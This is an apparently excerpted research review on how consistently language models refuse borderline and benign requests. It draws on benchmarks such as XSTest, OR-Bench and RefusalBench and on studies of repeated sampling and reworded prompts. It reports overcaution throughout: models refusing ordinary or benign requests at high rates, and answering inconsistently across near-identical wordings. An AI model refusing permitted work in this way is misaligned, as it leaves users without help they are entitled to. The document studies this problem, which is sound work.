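The XSTest requests have become ordinary cases for these models, though an early version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them in 2023. Refusal rates are higher on OR-Bench, but Cui and colleagues kept only requests that models had refused, so the higher rates do not show that generated requests are inherently closer to a model's boundary than handwritten ones.

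Some of those refusals may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests that pass their safety vote are harmful. That would be as many as 1,440 of the 80,000, which is more requests than the hard subset contains. Unless later checks removed the harmful requests, selecting for refusals would concentrate them in the hard subset.

A refusal rate does not show whether a model responds inconsistently to the same request, since a model that refuses 20% of requests may refuse the same ones every time. Jordan therefore took about 4,500 pairs of a model and a request it had refused, and repeated each request four times. The requests came from XSTest, OR-Bench and other collections of requests that were not plainly harmful. Only about 400 pairs (9%) produced a mixture of refusals and other answers. If a model refused a request 90% of the time, four attempts would give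 mixed results 34% of the time, so most of these decisions were probably more consistent than that. Jordan did not repeat requests that models had answered the first time, so the test misses some inconsistency.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) came closest to testing a person's judgement of what is borderline. The study gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 300 requests at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. The models refused "borderline" requests 0.3% of the time and requests at the next level, "likely harmful", 57% of the time. The requests that drew a mix of refusals and answers were therefore mostly ones the study had classed as worse than borderline.

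Gondil also reports that each model had at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that real ambiguity is rare. But with three answers per request, the rate can normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so this result was almost inevitable. The number of requests with mixed results across the three wordings is more useful. It ranged from 18 of 300 for Llama 3.1 405B to 75 for GPT-5.2.

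Asking the models to predict their own refusals gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 87% of all its predictions and 80% of its wrong ones, so its confidence did little to identify requests on which its behaviour was hard to predict. Sonnet 4.5's ratings were more useful. Its predictions were 98.3% accurate at the highest rating and about 80% accurate (calculated from Gondil's figures) at lower ones.

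A model can even refuse supposedly easy prompts more often than borderline ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts classed as benign and 51.9% of those classed as borderline.

A model can also answer one wording consistently and change its answer on another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) made five variants of each of 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections. Even with random sampling turned off, older and smaller models accepted some prompts and refused close variants. The similarity check was fairly loose, so some variants may have changed the meaning. Still, a policy writer who tests only one wording of an edge case may not notice that the model responds differently to a very similar one.

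*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compares a model's internal representations of harmful and benign prompts, then selects safe prompts near the border between the two groups. Policy writers can't see this border by reading the prompts.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can respond inconsistently where rules are unclear. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with varying amounts of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer).

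A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses were of the same kind. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A policy writer who noticed that gap and wrote examples about copyright would have targeted these models' uncertainty.

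Some of the instability may come from the model that classified the responses, since responses that reproduce part of a text are hard to classify. Larsen also sorted prompts into topics by keyword and did not ask policy writers which topics they found unclear, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have chosen copyright.
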